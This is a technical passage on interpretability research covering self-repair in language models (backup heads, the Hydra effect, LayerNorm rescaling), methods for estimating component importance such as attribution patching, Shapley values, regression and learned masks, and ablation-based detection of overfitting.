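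Gong and colleagues also calculated how much each group contributes directly to the logit difference. In the intact model, the name-movers contribute 2.52, the backups 0.57, and the other 133 heads −0.77. After the name-movers are removed, the backups contribute 1.68 and the other heads 0.39. These are increases of 1.11 and 1.17, so the eight documented backups supply only about half of the compensation. Some of the rest comes from heads that reduce the logit difference in the intact model and reduce it less after the removal.

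### The Hydra effect

Self-repair occurs when a behaviour partly survives an ablation because other components offset the loss. Researchers measure it by comparing two effects of the same ablation. The direct effect is the change in the answer's logit when every later component keeps its original output. The total effect is the change when later components' outputs can also change, as in an ordinary ablation.

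In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect for most prompts and layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. One would expect it to be larger, since an ablation can also disrupt later computations. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport a particular player is known for. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, so they named the effect after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Many late MLP blocks had been lowering the score of the model's top answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

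To measure the compensation, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. When a middle layer was removed, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit, and compensation was roughly linear in the loss. When layer 23 of 32 was removed, its direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts, and almost all of the compensation came from the MLP blocks. The comparison is not very informative for early layers, because they have almost no direct effect on the answer.

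Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2's backups came from training with dropout, which would favor networks with redundant components. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair, although it might encourage it.

Ablating a component can have a total effect of zero for at least two reasons, which McGrath and colleagues illustrate with a component that outputs x and a later one that responds to it. If the later component always outputs −x, it cancels the earlier component's contribution, so the network outputs 0 with or without the earlier component. If the later component instead outputs 0 when x is present and x when it is missing, the network outputs x in both cases. Ablating the earlier component has no effect in either network, but its contribution reaches the output only in the second.

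### Partial and noisy repair

The Chinchilla experiments removed whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads on general text, in models from several families. They defined

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, removing it should lower that logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

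"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair in the later layers of every model family tested, looking mainly at the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. The repair was usually incomplete, so removing a head still did some damage. It also varied greatly between tokens. The same head could get almost no compensation on one token and more than its whole contribution on another, so that the model did better without it. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the direct effect had no clear relationship to the damage caused by removing the head.

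Part of the repair comes from LayerNorm, through the same rescaling that gives entropy neurons their effect. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides by less and every remaining contribution grows. If S is the original divisor and S′ the new one, and nothing else changes, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

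Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The 2% increase in scale offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 drop, or 38%, although no later head or neuron has responded.

For one late head in Pythia-160M, the final LayerNorm divisor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across many layers and models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat the figure as rough because the percentages for individual tokens were often extreme and had to be capped between 0 and 100.

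Another part comes from neurons in the last MLP block that partly cancel what earlier heads write. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, even though the head's direct effect is 1. A few neurons can account for much of this repair. For one head in Llama 7B, the most important of the block's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved differ between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

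Neither mechanism requires a component that exists to replace another. The name "backup" may even be misleading, since Rushing and Nanda saw backup name-movers copying names in ordinary text when no heads had been removed. They speculate that many layers each act to reduce whatever error remains in the prediction. A later head would then copy a name only if no earlier head had done so. Some other heads, including those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have replacements.

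This measure covers only direct contributions to the logits. A head that works entirely by passing information to later heads has no direct effect, so this method cannot show whether anything replaces it.

### Finding backups by removing the main components first

If researchers already know the main components, they can search for backups by removing those first. Gong and colleagues call their version conditional co-ablation. They measure the effect of removing a candidate from the intact network, measure it again with a chosen set S already missing, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows:

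score(c) = V(z_S − z_S+c) − V(z − z_c).

Here z is the intact network's logits, z_c the logits after removing candidate c, z_S the logits after removing the set S, and z_S+c the logits after removing both. V measures the size of a change in the logits as its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact network's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Variance is suitable because it ignores a constant added to every logit, which doesn't change the probabilities.

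The method needs the second condition because no score based on one component's behaviour in the intact network can always identify a backup. Gong and colleagues prove this with a small example. The output is proportional to

q + (1 − q)b,

where q is 1 when the main components are present and 0 when they are missing, and b is the activation of a backup. A further component, n, has no connection to the output. Both b and n have an activation of 1. While q = 1 the output is 1 whatever b is, so removing b changes nothing and the slope of the output with respect to b is zero. The same is true of n. The two components have the same activation, the same slope and the same ablation effect, so any score calculated from these quantities must rank them equally. Once q = 0, removing b reduces the output from 1 to 0, while removing n still does nothing.

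The change in a candidate's effect is exactly the sum of its interactions with S, so subtracting the two conditions captures them all at once. If S contains two parts, s and t, the change in the logits equals I(c, s) + I(c, t) + I(c, s, t), where the last term is whatever the pairs leave unexplained. For 141 candidate heads and three name-movers, this takes 283 runs over the prompts, while measuring only the pairs takes 567 and misses interactions among more than two heads. The method needs fewer runs only if S is known in advance, whereas Shapley values and regression on random subsets do not require a chosen set.

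Gong and colleagues tested how well different scores identify the eight documented backups among the 141 heads. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Score | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| Damage from removing the head alone | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate on the intact model | 0.665 |
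| Damage after the name-movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Similarity to the name-movers' activity in the intact model | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The gain over 0.758 comes from the subtraction, which lowers the scores of heads that matter in both conditions. The 0.93 is evidence that the intact model contains clues about its backups. This is consistent with the proof, because the score depends on how each head compares with the name-movers, not on the head alone.

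Despite the area of 0.941, only four of the eight highest-scoring heads were documented backups. With eight backups among 141 heads, a good overall ranking can still have many errors at the top. The list of backups also came from experiments that removed the name-movers, which favours any method that does the same. To check for this bias, Gong and colleagues built a second reference list of five weakly contributing heads, using only attention patterns, weights and direct contributions in the intact model. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on that list, and single ablation scored 0.444.

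The results depend heavily on the choice of S. When Gong and colleagues tried other trios of heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage, the area fell to about 0.40. To test whether the selected heads compensate for the loss of the name-movers, they removed the name-movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their intact outputs so that these heads could not respond. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and an average of 0.27 for random heads, though the random result varied widely.

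The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. In twelve tests on four kinds of head in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between a head's score and the repair it carried averaged only 0.12, although it was positive in eleven. Gong and colleagues also tested eight other models, removing four induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, along with ten heads chosen by a score. The ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than random heads in every model. But in three of the eight, heads chosen by their individual damage in the intact model did even more.

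### Ablations as doses

*The Hydra Effect* and *Conditional Co-Ablation* both describe components that take over after an ablation. In October 2026, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* proposed instead that the connections responsible are already active in the intact network, and that the ablation only changes the strength of the signal they carry.

The main experiments used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in one fact. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had to label each statement "True" or "False". In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the gap between the two answers' scores.

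Suppose that a core neuron has a value of 3 on the true statement and 1 on its false partner. The account assigns any replacement value v a dose

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/D,

where m is the midpoint of the two values and D is the partner's value minus the original one. Here m is 2 and D is −2, so λ = v − 2. Leaving the neuron at 3 gives a dose of 1, which is the intact network. Setting it to 2 gives 0, which removes the distinction between true and false, and setting it to 1 gives −1, which reverses the distinction. Zero ablation gives −2, a stronger reversal than any swap between the two statements. If the neuron's average over the dataset is 2.5, mean ablation gives 0.5 and leaves half of the signal in place.

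With zero, mean or resample ablation, the data therefore determine the dose, which differs between prompts. The dose is especially large when a neuron's two values are close together, because D is then small. Under mean ablation, its magnitude reached 5.1. These differences in dose could explain some of the variation Rushing and Nanda found between tokens, although nobody has tested that on general text.

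The next step is to measure how later parts of the network respond to each dose. With the core held at a given dose, the experimenters replaced a later part's activation with its value on the partner statement, and recorded how much the gap between the right and wrong answers fell. This is the part's contribution, E. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1 it was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

The term "own" is the part's contribution that does not depend on the core, and the slope γ is the strength of its connection to the core. A part with a negative slope is a counterweight, because it helps the answer less, or opposes it more, when the core's signal is strong. One such neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 in the intact network, summed over true and false statements, and +1.1 when the core was fully reversed. According to this account, the neuron always responds to the core in the same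 way, and its contribution changed because the core's signal did. Comparing only these two conditions could instead suggest that its response to the core had changed to compensate for the reversal.

Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, which support the answer more when the core is strong. Lines fitted at doses of −1, 0 and 1 predicted the responses at −½ and ½, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The weights alone partly predicted the strength of a slope, which had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with how well a part's input weights lined up with the core's output.

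### Does anything switch on?

The disagreement with *Conditional Co-Ablation* is smaller than it looks, because a component can be dormant and still have a slope. In the opening example, if v stays at 1 while u falls gradually from 1 to 0, removing v reduces the output by 1 − u, an amount that rises in a straight line from zero to the whole output. Similarly, the effect of removing the backup in Gong and colleagues' proof is 1 − q. They would call the backup dormant because removing it from the intact network has no effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* would call it a counterweight whose own contribution and slope happen to cancel when the core is intact.

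The accounts differ when a backup has a threshold. If v is 0.5 instead of 1, removing it has no effect until u falls below 0.5, and the effect then grows as u falls further. A straight line would not describe this pattern, and it is fair to say that the backup switches on.

The backups in GPT-2 small mostly seem to take over gradually. Gong and colleagues scaled down the name-movers in steps of a quarter and measured the average extra damage from removing a backup at each step. The damage rose almost evenly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. This favours the dose account, in which a backup does more as the name-movers weaken, but it isn't conclusive, because the average could also rise evenly if a backup switched on abruptly at a different point for each prompt.

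*Every Ablation Is a Dose* also tested IOI, by swapping the signal in two of the three name-movers and measuring ten later heads. Seven responded linearly, all in the direction that offset the change. One of the heads that work against the right name had by far the steepest slope. Another of these heads had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the experimenters also controlled the first one. The last two, both documented backups, showed no measurable response.

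One of those two unresponsive heads, head 6 in layer 10 (counting from zero), is Gong and colleagues' main example of a dormant backup. Its direct contribution tripled in their experiment, from 0.07 to 0.21. However, they removed three name-movers instead of swapping the signal in two, and they measured only the head's direct contribution. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* does not rule out real switches, meaning parts that have almost no connection to the core in the intact network and become active only after an ablation, and this head is a good place to look for one.

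The account fits the erasing neurons well. A neuron that subtracts 0.7 for every 1 that a head adds is a counterweight with a fixed negative slope, which is consistent with McGrath and colleagues' earlier finding that compensation was roughly linear. LayerNorm fits less well, because its rescaling affects every contribution and does not depend on a particular connection to the core. In the True/False experiments, LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three neurons examined most closely. It also could not have produced the change from −2.1 to +1.1, because dividing by a different positive number never reverses a sign.

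This doesn't refute Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30%, because deleting a component usually shrinks the residual stream, while swapping a signal for its opposite doesn't necessarily do so. When Gong and colleagues held LayerNorm's divisors fixed during their zero ablations, the backups kept about 81% of their growth in importance, so rescaling contributed to the rest. The claim in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation is therefore too strong for ordinary ablations, where rescaling and standing connections both contribute.

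The straight line also has a narrow range. The experiments covered one-word True/False answers in four models and a single naming task in GPT-2 small. The experimenters chose the 81 directions for promoting or suppressing words related to truth and falsity, so the sample was not random. Most responses level off beyond a dose of −1, and only ten of the 68 stay on their lines. Ordinary ablations often fall outside the range. On IOI, mean ablation fell outside it for 40% of prompt pairs at one name-mover and 8% at the other.

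Researchers can test directly whether a backup switches on at a threshold by scaling a component down in small steps, removing the suspected backup at each step, and plotting the extra damage separately for each prompt. The line should slope from the start if the connection is always active, but stay flat and then rise if the backup switches on at a threshold.

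## Estimating importance when combinations are too many to test

Conditional co-ablation takes few experiments only if the experimenter already knows which components to remove first. Otherwise, the number of possible experiments grows very quickly with the number of components. Testing n components one at a time takes n ablations, testing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2, and testing every subset takes 2ⁿ. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, that means 144 single ablations, 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

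Even ablating components one at a time can require too many tests. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). In Chinchilla 70B, treating each neuron at each token of a 1,024-token prompt as a separate target gives 2.7 billion targets (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

Removing components one at a time doesn't reliably reveal the best combination to remove. In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) removed layers from a language model and measured its perplexity, where lower is better. Layers 27 and 10 did the least damage when removed individually, and removing both gave a perplexity of 15.454. Removing layers 10 and 11 gave 15.428. The difference is tiny for two layers, but such errors can add up as more layers are removed.

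When there are too many combinations to test, researchers mainly estimate importance using gradients, Shapley values, regression or learned masks. Two toy networks, similar to the earlier ones for interactions, help to compare these methods. Each has two components, u and v, which equal 1 normally and 0 when ablated. The first network outputs u + v − uv, so either component is enough for an output of 1, while the second outputs uv, so it needs both.

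### Gradient approximations

Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing a component's output a with another value a′ without making the replacement. It multiplies the size of the change by the slope of the loss:

Δ ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇L(a).

One backward pass gives the slope for every component at once. If the replacement activation a′ comes from a second input, scoring all the components takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Mozer and Smolensky also estimated relevance from a slope in 1989.

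The estimate fails when a function saturates, meaning it has levelled off at the component's current value. Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens, and its attention to the first is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is a score. The attention is 0.998 at s = 6 and 0.119 at s = −2, so changing the score from 6 to −2 lowers the attention by 0.88. But the slope at s = 6 is only 0.0025, and multiplying it by the change of −8 gives an estimated fall of 0.02, 45 times too small.

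The same problem affects every component if the metric is the divergence from the intact network's predictions. This divergence is at its minimum, zero, in the intact network, so its slope there is zero and attribution patching gives every component a score of zero. Attribution patching therefore can't be used to estimate the version of the ablation loss gap that Li and Janson use.

Hanna and colleagues' remedy is EAP-IG, one of the two methods that Li and Subramani used to find circuits. It averages the slope at several points between two inputs x and x′:

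Δ ≈ (a′ − a) · (1/m) Σ ∇L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1 to m.

The points are blends of the two inputs' token vectors, and the slope is always with respect to the component. If the score in the attention example moves evenly from −2 to 6, averaging over five points predicts a fall of 0.78, close to the true 0.88. Hanna and colleagues also used five points, which takes about five times as much computation as the basic version. On many of their six tasks, the method found circuits that reproduced GPT-2 small's behaviour better than the basic version's circuits did, although circuits based on real patching were sometimes better still. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight path with one that follows the gradients, to avoid flat regions. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that EAP-IG, like counterfactual ablation, still needs a matched second input.

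Kramár and colleagues fix the attention problem more directly. They recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. They also address cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component adds 1 to the output directly and subtracts 0.95 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, which is 20 times too small. To reduce this error, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the results, which takes one backward pass per layer.

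Recomputing attention corrects only the first nonlinear step after the replacement. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that most of the error comes from the network's response further downstream. Zhang and Wang's correction adds ½δᵀHδ, where δ = a′ − a and H contains the curvatures of the metric with respect to the component. This term is the same kind as Le Cun and colleagues' hu²/2. For large changes, they split δ into smaller steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

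| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction works well on IOI in two of the models but barely works on factual recall. In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error.

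Rough estimates can still help sort connections by importance. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) reports only a weak match between attribution patching's estimates and the real effects (R² = 0.27) on a small model that completes documentation for Python functions. The estimates tended to be about twice as large as the real effects. Yet on two of three tasks, attribution patching did better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand. ACDC is a slower search that ablates connections one by one and deletes those that hardly matter.

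### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a reward among players. For a network, it is the average gain from adding component i, over every order in which the components could join:

φᵢ = average over orders of [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)],

where S is the set of components that joined before i, and V is the network's performance with only those components intact.

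In the toy network where either component is enough, the output V is 0 with neither component and 1 with one or both. Whichever of u and v is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each component a credit of ½, and the credits add up to the network's full output of 1. Removing one component at a time would have given both a score of zero.

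Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, show that the Shapley value is the only way to divide a network's performance among its components that has three properties they consider desirable: interchangeable components get equal credit, a component that never changes performance gets none, and a component's credit for the sum of two metrics is the sum of its credits for each. Calculating it exactly requires testing all 2ⁿ subsets of n components, so they sample random orders in which to remove the components. They stop following an order once performance has collapsed, which reduces computation roughly tenfold. To find the top k components, they keep a confidence interval for each one and continue sampling only those whose interval still contains the k-th largest value. This gives about another tenfold reduction; in an image network with 2,976 filters, most filters needed fewer than 10,000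 samples instead of around 100,000.

In Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, setting the ten filters with the highest Shapley values to their means lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and setting the top twenty lowered it to 8%. Doing the same to twenty random filters made no difference. The random filters came from anywhere in the network, so the comparison doesn't control for depth.

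A component can have a high Shapley value even if the intact network does not depend on it. The average gives equal weight to every size of S, so half of the weight falls on networks missing more than half of their components. Dividing credit also makes redundant components look unimportant. If ten components are interchangeable, each gets a tenth of the credit, and someone who prunes the lowest-ranked components might remove all ten.

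Ding and colleagues used Shapley values to prune layers. They measured a language model's perplexity with random sets of layers removed, trained a small network to predict the results for other sets, and calculated Shapley values from the predictions. With twelve layers removed from Llama 2 7B, their method gave a perplexity of 38.1 on Wikipedia text, compared with 58.1 for a method that removes layers one by one. In the same test on Llama 3 8B, their method did worse, with a perplexity of 304.5 compared with 126.9.

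### Regression on random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, treat importance as a prediction problem. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), works separately for each example:

1. Ablate a random 5% or 10% of the components and record the network's output on the example.
2. Repeat this many thousands of times with different random subsets.
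3. Fit the linear model output ≈ b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is 1 if component i was intact and 0 if it was ablated.
4. Ablate new random subsets and check how well the model predicts the outputs.

The weight wᵢ is the estimated contribution of component i when a few others are also missing. Shah and colleagues measured the output as the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong classes. They used 100,000 random ablations for ResNet-50, which has 22,720 filters, and 200,000 for a vision transformer with 82,944 components.

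On unseen subsets of ResNet-50's filters, COAR's predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the real outputs, compared with 0.34 for adding up the effects of single ablations. COAR needed about four times as many runs, but it also beat the alternatives when fitted on two to five times fewer runs. A correlation of 0.65 still leaves more than half of the variation between subsets unexplained. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model is a simplification, since components interact.

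Testing on random subsets is also a fairly weak test. When 5% of the components are removed, any particular pair is missing in only about one run in 400. A linear model can therefore score well and still be badly wrong about two components that back each other up. Removing deliberately chosen components is a stricter test. Shah and colleagues used COAR to pick eight of ResNet-50's filters whose removal should lower its accuracy on the class "chain-link fence". Removing them reduced accuracy on that class from 66% to 20% and hardly changed overall accuracy.

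### Learned masks

A learned mask searches directly for a small set of connections that is enough for the task. Each connection k has a coefficient αₖ, and the next component receives

αₖA(x) + (1 − αₖ)a,

where a is the replacement value. A coefficient of 1 keeps the connection and 0 ablates it. Training minimises the ablation loss gap plus a penalty for each connection kept.

Adjusting the coefficients directly often leaves them stuck between 0 and 1. Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling instead learns a probability θₖ that the connection belongs in the circuit. With w = θₖ(1 − θₖ), it sets αₖ on each input to

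- a random value between 0 and 1, with probability w;
- 1, with probability θₖ − w/2;
- 0, with probability 1 − θₖ − w/2.

When θₖ is 0.5, for example, these probabilities are 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%. The algorithm averages the slope of the loss with respect to αₖ over the inputs where αₖ was strictly between 0 and 1, adds the slope of the penalty, and uses the sum to adjust θₖ. Sampling αₖ uniformly avoids the saturation problem because the average slope between 0 and 1 equals the difference in loss between keeping the connection and ablating it. Other connections are randomly ablated at the same time, so the estimate also reflects interactions between connections.

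Learned masks suit optimal ablation because the best constants depend on which other components are ablated. ACDC would have to refit the constants for every candidate circuit, while learning a mask can train them alongside the probabilities.

Using counterfactual ablation on IOI, the algorithm found a 385-connection circuit with a gap of 0.220. This circuit had 52% fewer connections than the smallest ACDC circuit with a similar gap, and its gap was 48% lower than that of the best ACDC circuit of similar size. For circuits of 1,000 connections, optimal ablation gave a gap 32% lower than counterfactual ablation and 62% lower than mean ablation.

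### The same pair under each method

The toy networks show how much the choice of method affects the credit that u and v receive.

| Method | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Removing each alone | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Attribution patching | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Slope averaged along a path, many steps | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Regression with 5% removed | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.95 and 0.95 |
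| Learned mask | keeps one | keeps both |

Attribution patching misses backup components because it approximates the effect of ablating one component at a time. Averaging gradients along a path between the two inputs gives a different answer because both components change together, so the result no longer estimates the effect of removing one alone. Shapley values show that the pair matters, but not whether either component is enough or both are needed.

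The regression weights depend on how many components the experimenter removes. If each component is removed half of the time, all four weights become ½. A learned mask distinguishes the two networks, but which equivalent components it keeps is arbitrary, so a connection it leaves out may still be important.

### What single changes cannot determine

Changing components one at a time can leave a network's mechanism undetermined even if every measurement is exact. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) explains this with two connected sites, A and B, whose outputs are a and b. Suppose that A affects B through the linear connection b = ma + c. Changing A alone also changes B, so b stays equal to ma + c. Changing B alone leaves a at its original value a₀. The interaction term

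g = (a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

is therefore zero in every state the experimenter visits, and no single change can reveal whether the network's output includes it.

For example, suppose component B copies component A's output, so b = a, and both equal 1 in the intact network. One mechanism outputs a + b and another outputs a + b + 5(a − 1)(b − a). Both output 2 in the intact network, 0 if the experimenter sets A to 0, and 1 if the experimenter sets only B to 0. When a and b can only be 0 or 1, the mechanisms disagree only if the experimenter sets A to 0 and holds B at 1. The first then outputs 1 and the second outputs −4.

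Kadu and colleagues count how much remains undetermined if the mechanism could be any cubic polynomial in the sites' outputs. With two sites, such a polynomial has 10 coefficients. Single changes along linear connections can determine only 7 independent combinations of these, leaving 3 dimensions (30.0%) undetermined. With five sites, there are 56 coefficients and 16 such combinations, leaving 71.4% undetermined. These figures apply to exactly linear connections. Through an idealised normalisation step, only terms of degree five or higher can go undetected, and through a softmax, no polynomial term can.

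Real networks are not exactly linear, so the limit is less strict. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, changing one site at a time could in principle distinguish every pair of cubic mechanisms. But the term g was usually much harder to detect this way. In 171 of the runs, its mean square was more than ten times larger when both sites changed together than when only one did.

To test for an interaction directly, Kadu and colleagues measure the output Y in four conditions:

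T = Y(both changed) − Y(only A changed, B held) − Y(only B changed) + Y(neither changed).

If T is zero, changing B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. T resembles the interaction score for backups, except that B cannot respond to the change in A.

Kadu and colleagues applied the test to part of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where S-inhibition heads steer the name-movers away from the repeated name. Changing an S-inhibition head altered a name-mover's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size. The largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. When they repeated the test on 24 new prompts, the results met both size limits they had set in advance. They still call the result exploratory, because the effects in control heads were mostly too small to measure reliably.

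This result supports adding up the two heads' contributions when their outputs are fixed. It doesn't test whether an S-inhibition head performs its main role in the circuit, which is to change what a name-mover writes. The result is also compatible with the large interaction between name-movers and their backups, because the backups could change their outputs when the name-movers were removed.

### Which estimates to confirm

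Estimated effects need some confirmation by real ablation, because the scores from Li and Subramani's two methods had a rank correlation of only 0.36 even on the same example. The components with the largest estimated effects should be ablated first, since this quickly shows which ones the method has overrated.

Components that attribution patching underrates are harder to find. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the curvature correction by the size of the original estimate, and suggest flagging components whose ratio is above 0.3. One head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small had the seventh-largest real effect on IOI but ranked 27th under attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32. In Pythia-410M, the 0.3 threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate.

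A random sample of the remaining components is also worth testing. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) made 256 real measurements in each 14,336-neuron layer of Gemma-2-9B. They used some on neurons sampled evenly across the range of estimates and the rest on the neurons with the largest estimates, then added the sample's median error to every untested estimate. The average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used all the measurements on the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. Correcting the other estimates by the median error of the largest ones made them worse in eight of nine settings. For finding just the ten most important neurons, testing only the largest estimates worked about as well.

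Kramár and colleagues replace random subsets of the untested components and compare the results when each component is and isn't replaced. This puts an upper bound on the size of any effect still missed, at a chosen level of confidence, provided that the components' effects roughly add up.

Accurate estimates for single components don't guarantee that a set of them behaves as predicted, so experimenters should also ablate the proposed set as a whole. For a learned mask, they should also try swapping in connections the mask left out. If a conclusion depends on how two connected components combine, the four-condition test adds only two measurements to the usual single changes.

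## Detecting overfitting with ablation

A network overfits when further training improves its answers on the training examples but not on new ones. Developers usually detect this by comparing the training loss with the validation loss. Ablation is another test, and it needs only the training data. As units are removed, a network that has memorised its training examples one by one should get worse at them after fewer removals than a network that has learned a general rule.

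### The cumulative ablation curve

To run the test, the experimenter removes more and more of the network and plots the accuracy that remains:

1. Put the units in a random order.
2. Set the first few to zero, run the network on the training examples and record its accuracy.
3. Zero a few more and measure again, until none are left.
4. Repeat with other random orders and average the curves.
5. Calculate the area under the average curve.

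The curve starts at the network's training accuracy and ends at chance. In this invented example, two networks that sort images into ten classes both fit their training data perfectly:

| Share of units removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 100% | 95% | 80% | 40% | 10% | 0.675 |
| Network B | 100% | 60% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 0.400 |

Network B has the smaller area, so it is more fragile and, on this reasoning, more likely to have memorised its data.

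### Networks that had to memorise

The main evidence comes from the 2018 study by Morcos and colleagues. They shuffled some or all of the training labels to produce networks that had to memorise. A shuffled label has nothing to do with its image, so a network can learn it only by storing it. The study used a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They measured accuracy on the training data because a network trained on random labels is already at chance on new images, and ablation could not lower its accuracy further.

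Nearly all the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, but those trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much sooner as units were removed. Networks trained with more shuffled labels did not always lose accuracy sooner than those trained with fewer. In the two larger networks, Morcos and colleagues removed feature maps only from the last three layers, so the results don't show how fragile the earlier layers were. Adding random noise to every unit gave the same result in the digit and CIFAR-10 networks, so the fragility is not limited to the removal of whole units.

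Networks trained on correct labels showed a similar pattern. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture on the same CIFAR-10 images, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five that generalised worst were more fragile than the five that generalised best. Across all 200, a smaller area under the ablation curve tended to go with a larger generalisation error, although the networks formed separate clusters instead of a smooth trend. Since the learning rate varied, it might have affected both fragility and generalisation without either causing the other.

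### Replacing a held-out set

If fragility tracks generalisation, a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. Morcos and colleagues tried this on a digit network and found that the area began to fall at the same point in training at which the training and test losses began to diverge. Over the course of training, the area and the test loss had a rank correlation of −0.728. (The paper's text and its figure caption disagree about whether this figure comes from the digit network or from a CIFAR-10 network.)

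They also used the area to choose training settings. They trained 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of settings, and found a rank correlation of 0.914 between area and test accuracy. They then repeatedly drew 48 of the combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area. It had the highest test accuracy of the 48 in 13% of draws, one of the five highest in 83% and one of the ten highest in 98%. Picking at random would give about 2%, 10% and 21%. On average, its test accuracy was one percentage point below the best of the 48.

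These results show that the area can replace a held-out set, but not that it gives an earlier warning. The area began to fall when the losses diverged, which a developer with validation data would have seen at the same time. The validation loss also takes less compute, since it needs only one pass through a small dataset. Measuring the area with twenty points on the curve and ten random orders takes 200 passes through the training examples, though Morcos and colleagues suggest that a few points might be enough.

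The area is more useful when held-out data are missing or unreliable. Someone with very few labelled examples could train on all of them and still use the area to check for overfitting. If some validation examples have leaked into the training data, a network can achieve a low validation loss by memorising them. The ablation curve doesn't use the validation set, but Morcos and colleagues did not test the method on contaminated data.

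The area also means little by itself, because the curve depends on the network's architecture and how it was trained. A developer therefore needs to compare it with the areas for similar networks or earlier versions of the same one.

### Why memorisation might cause fragility

Morcos and colleagues explain their results using description length, the amount of information needed to specify what a network does. A network that memorises has a longer description than one that has learned a rule, so it should use more of its capacity and therefore more of its units. Removing a random unit is then more likely to destroy something the network depends on.

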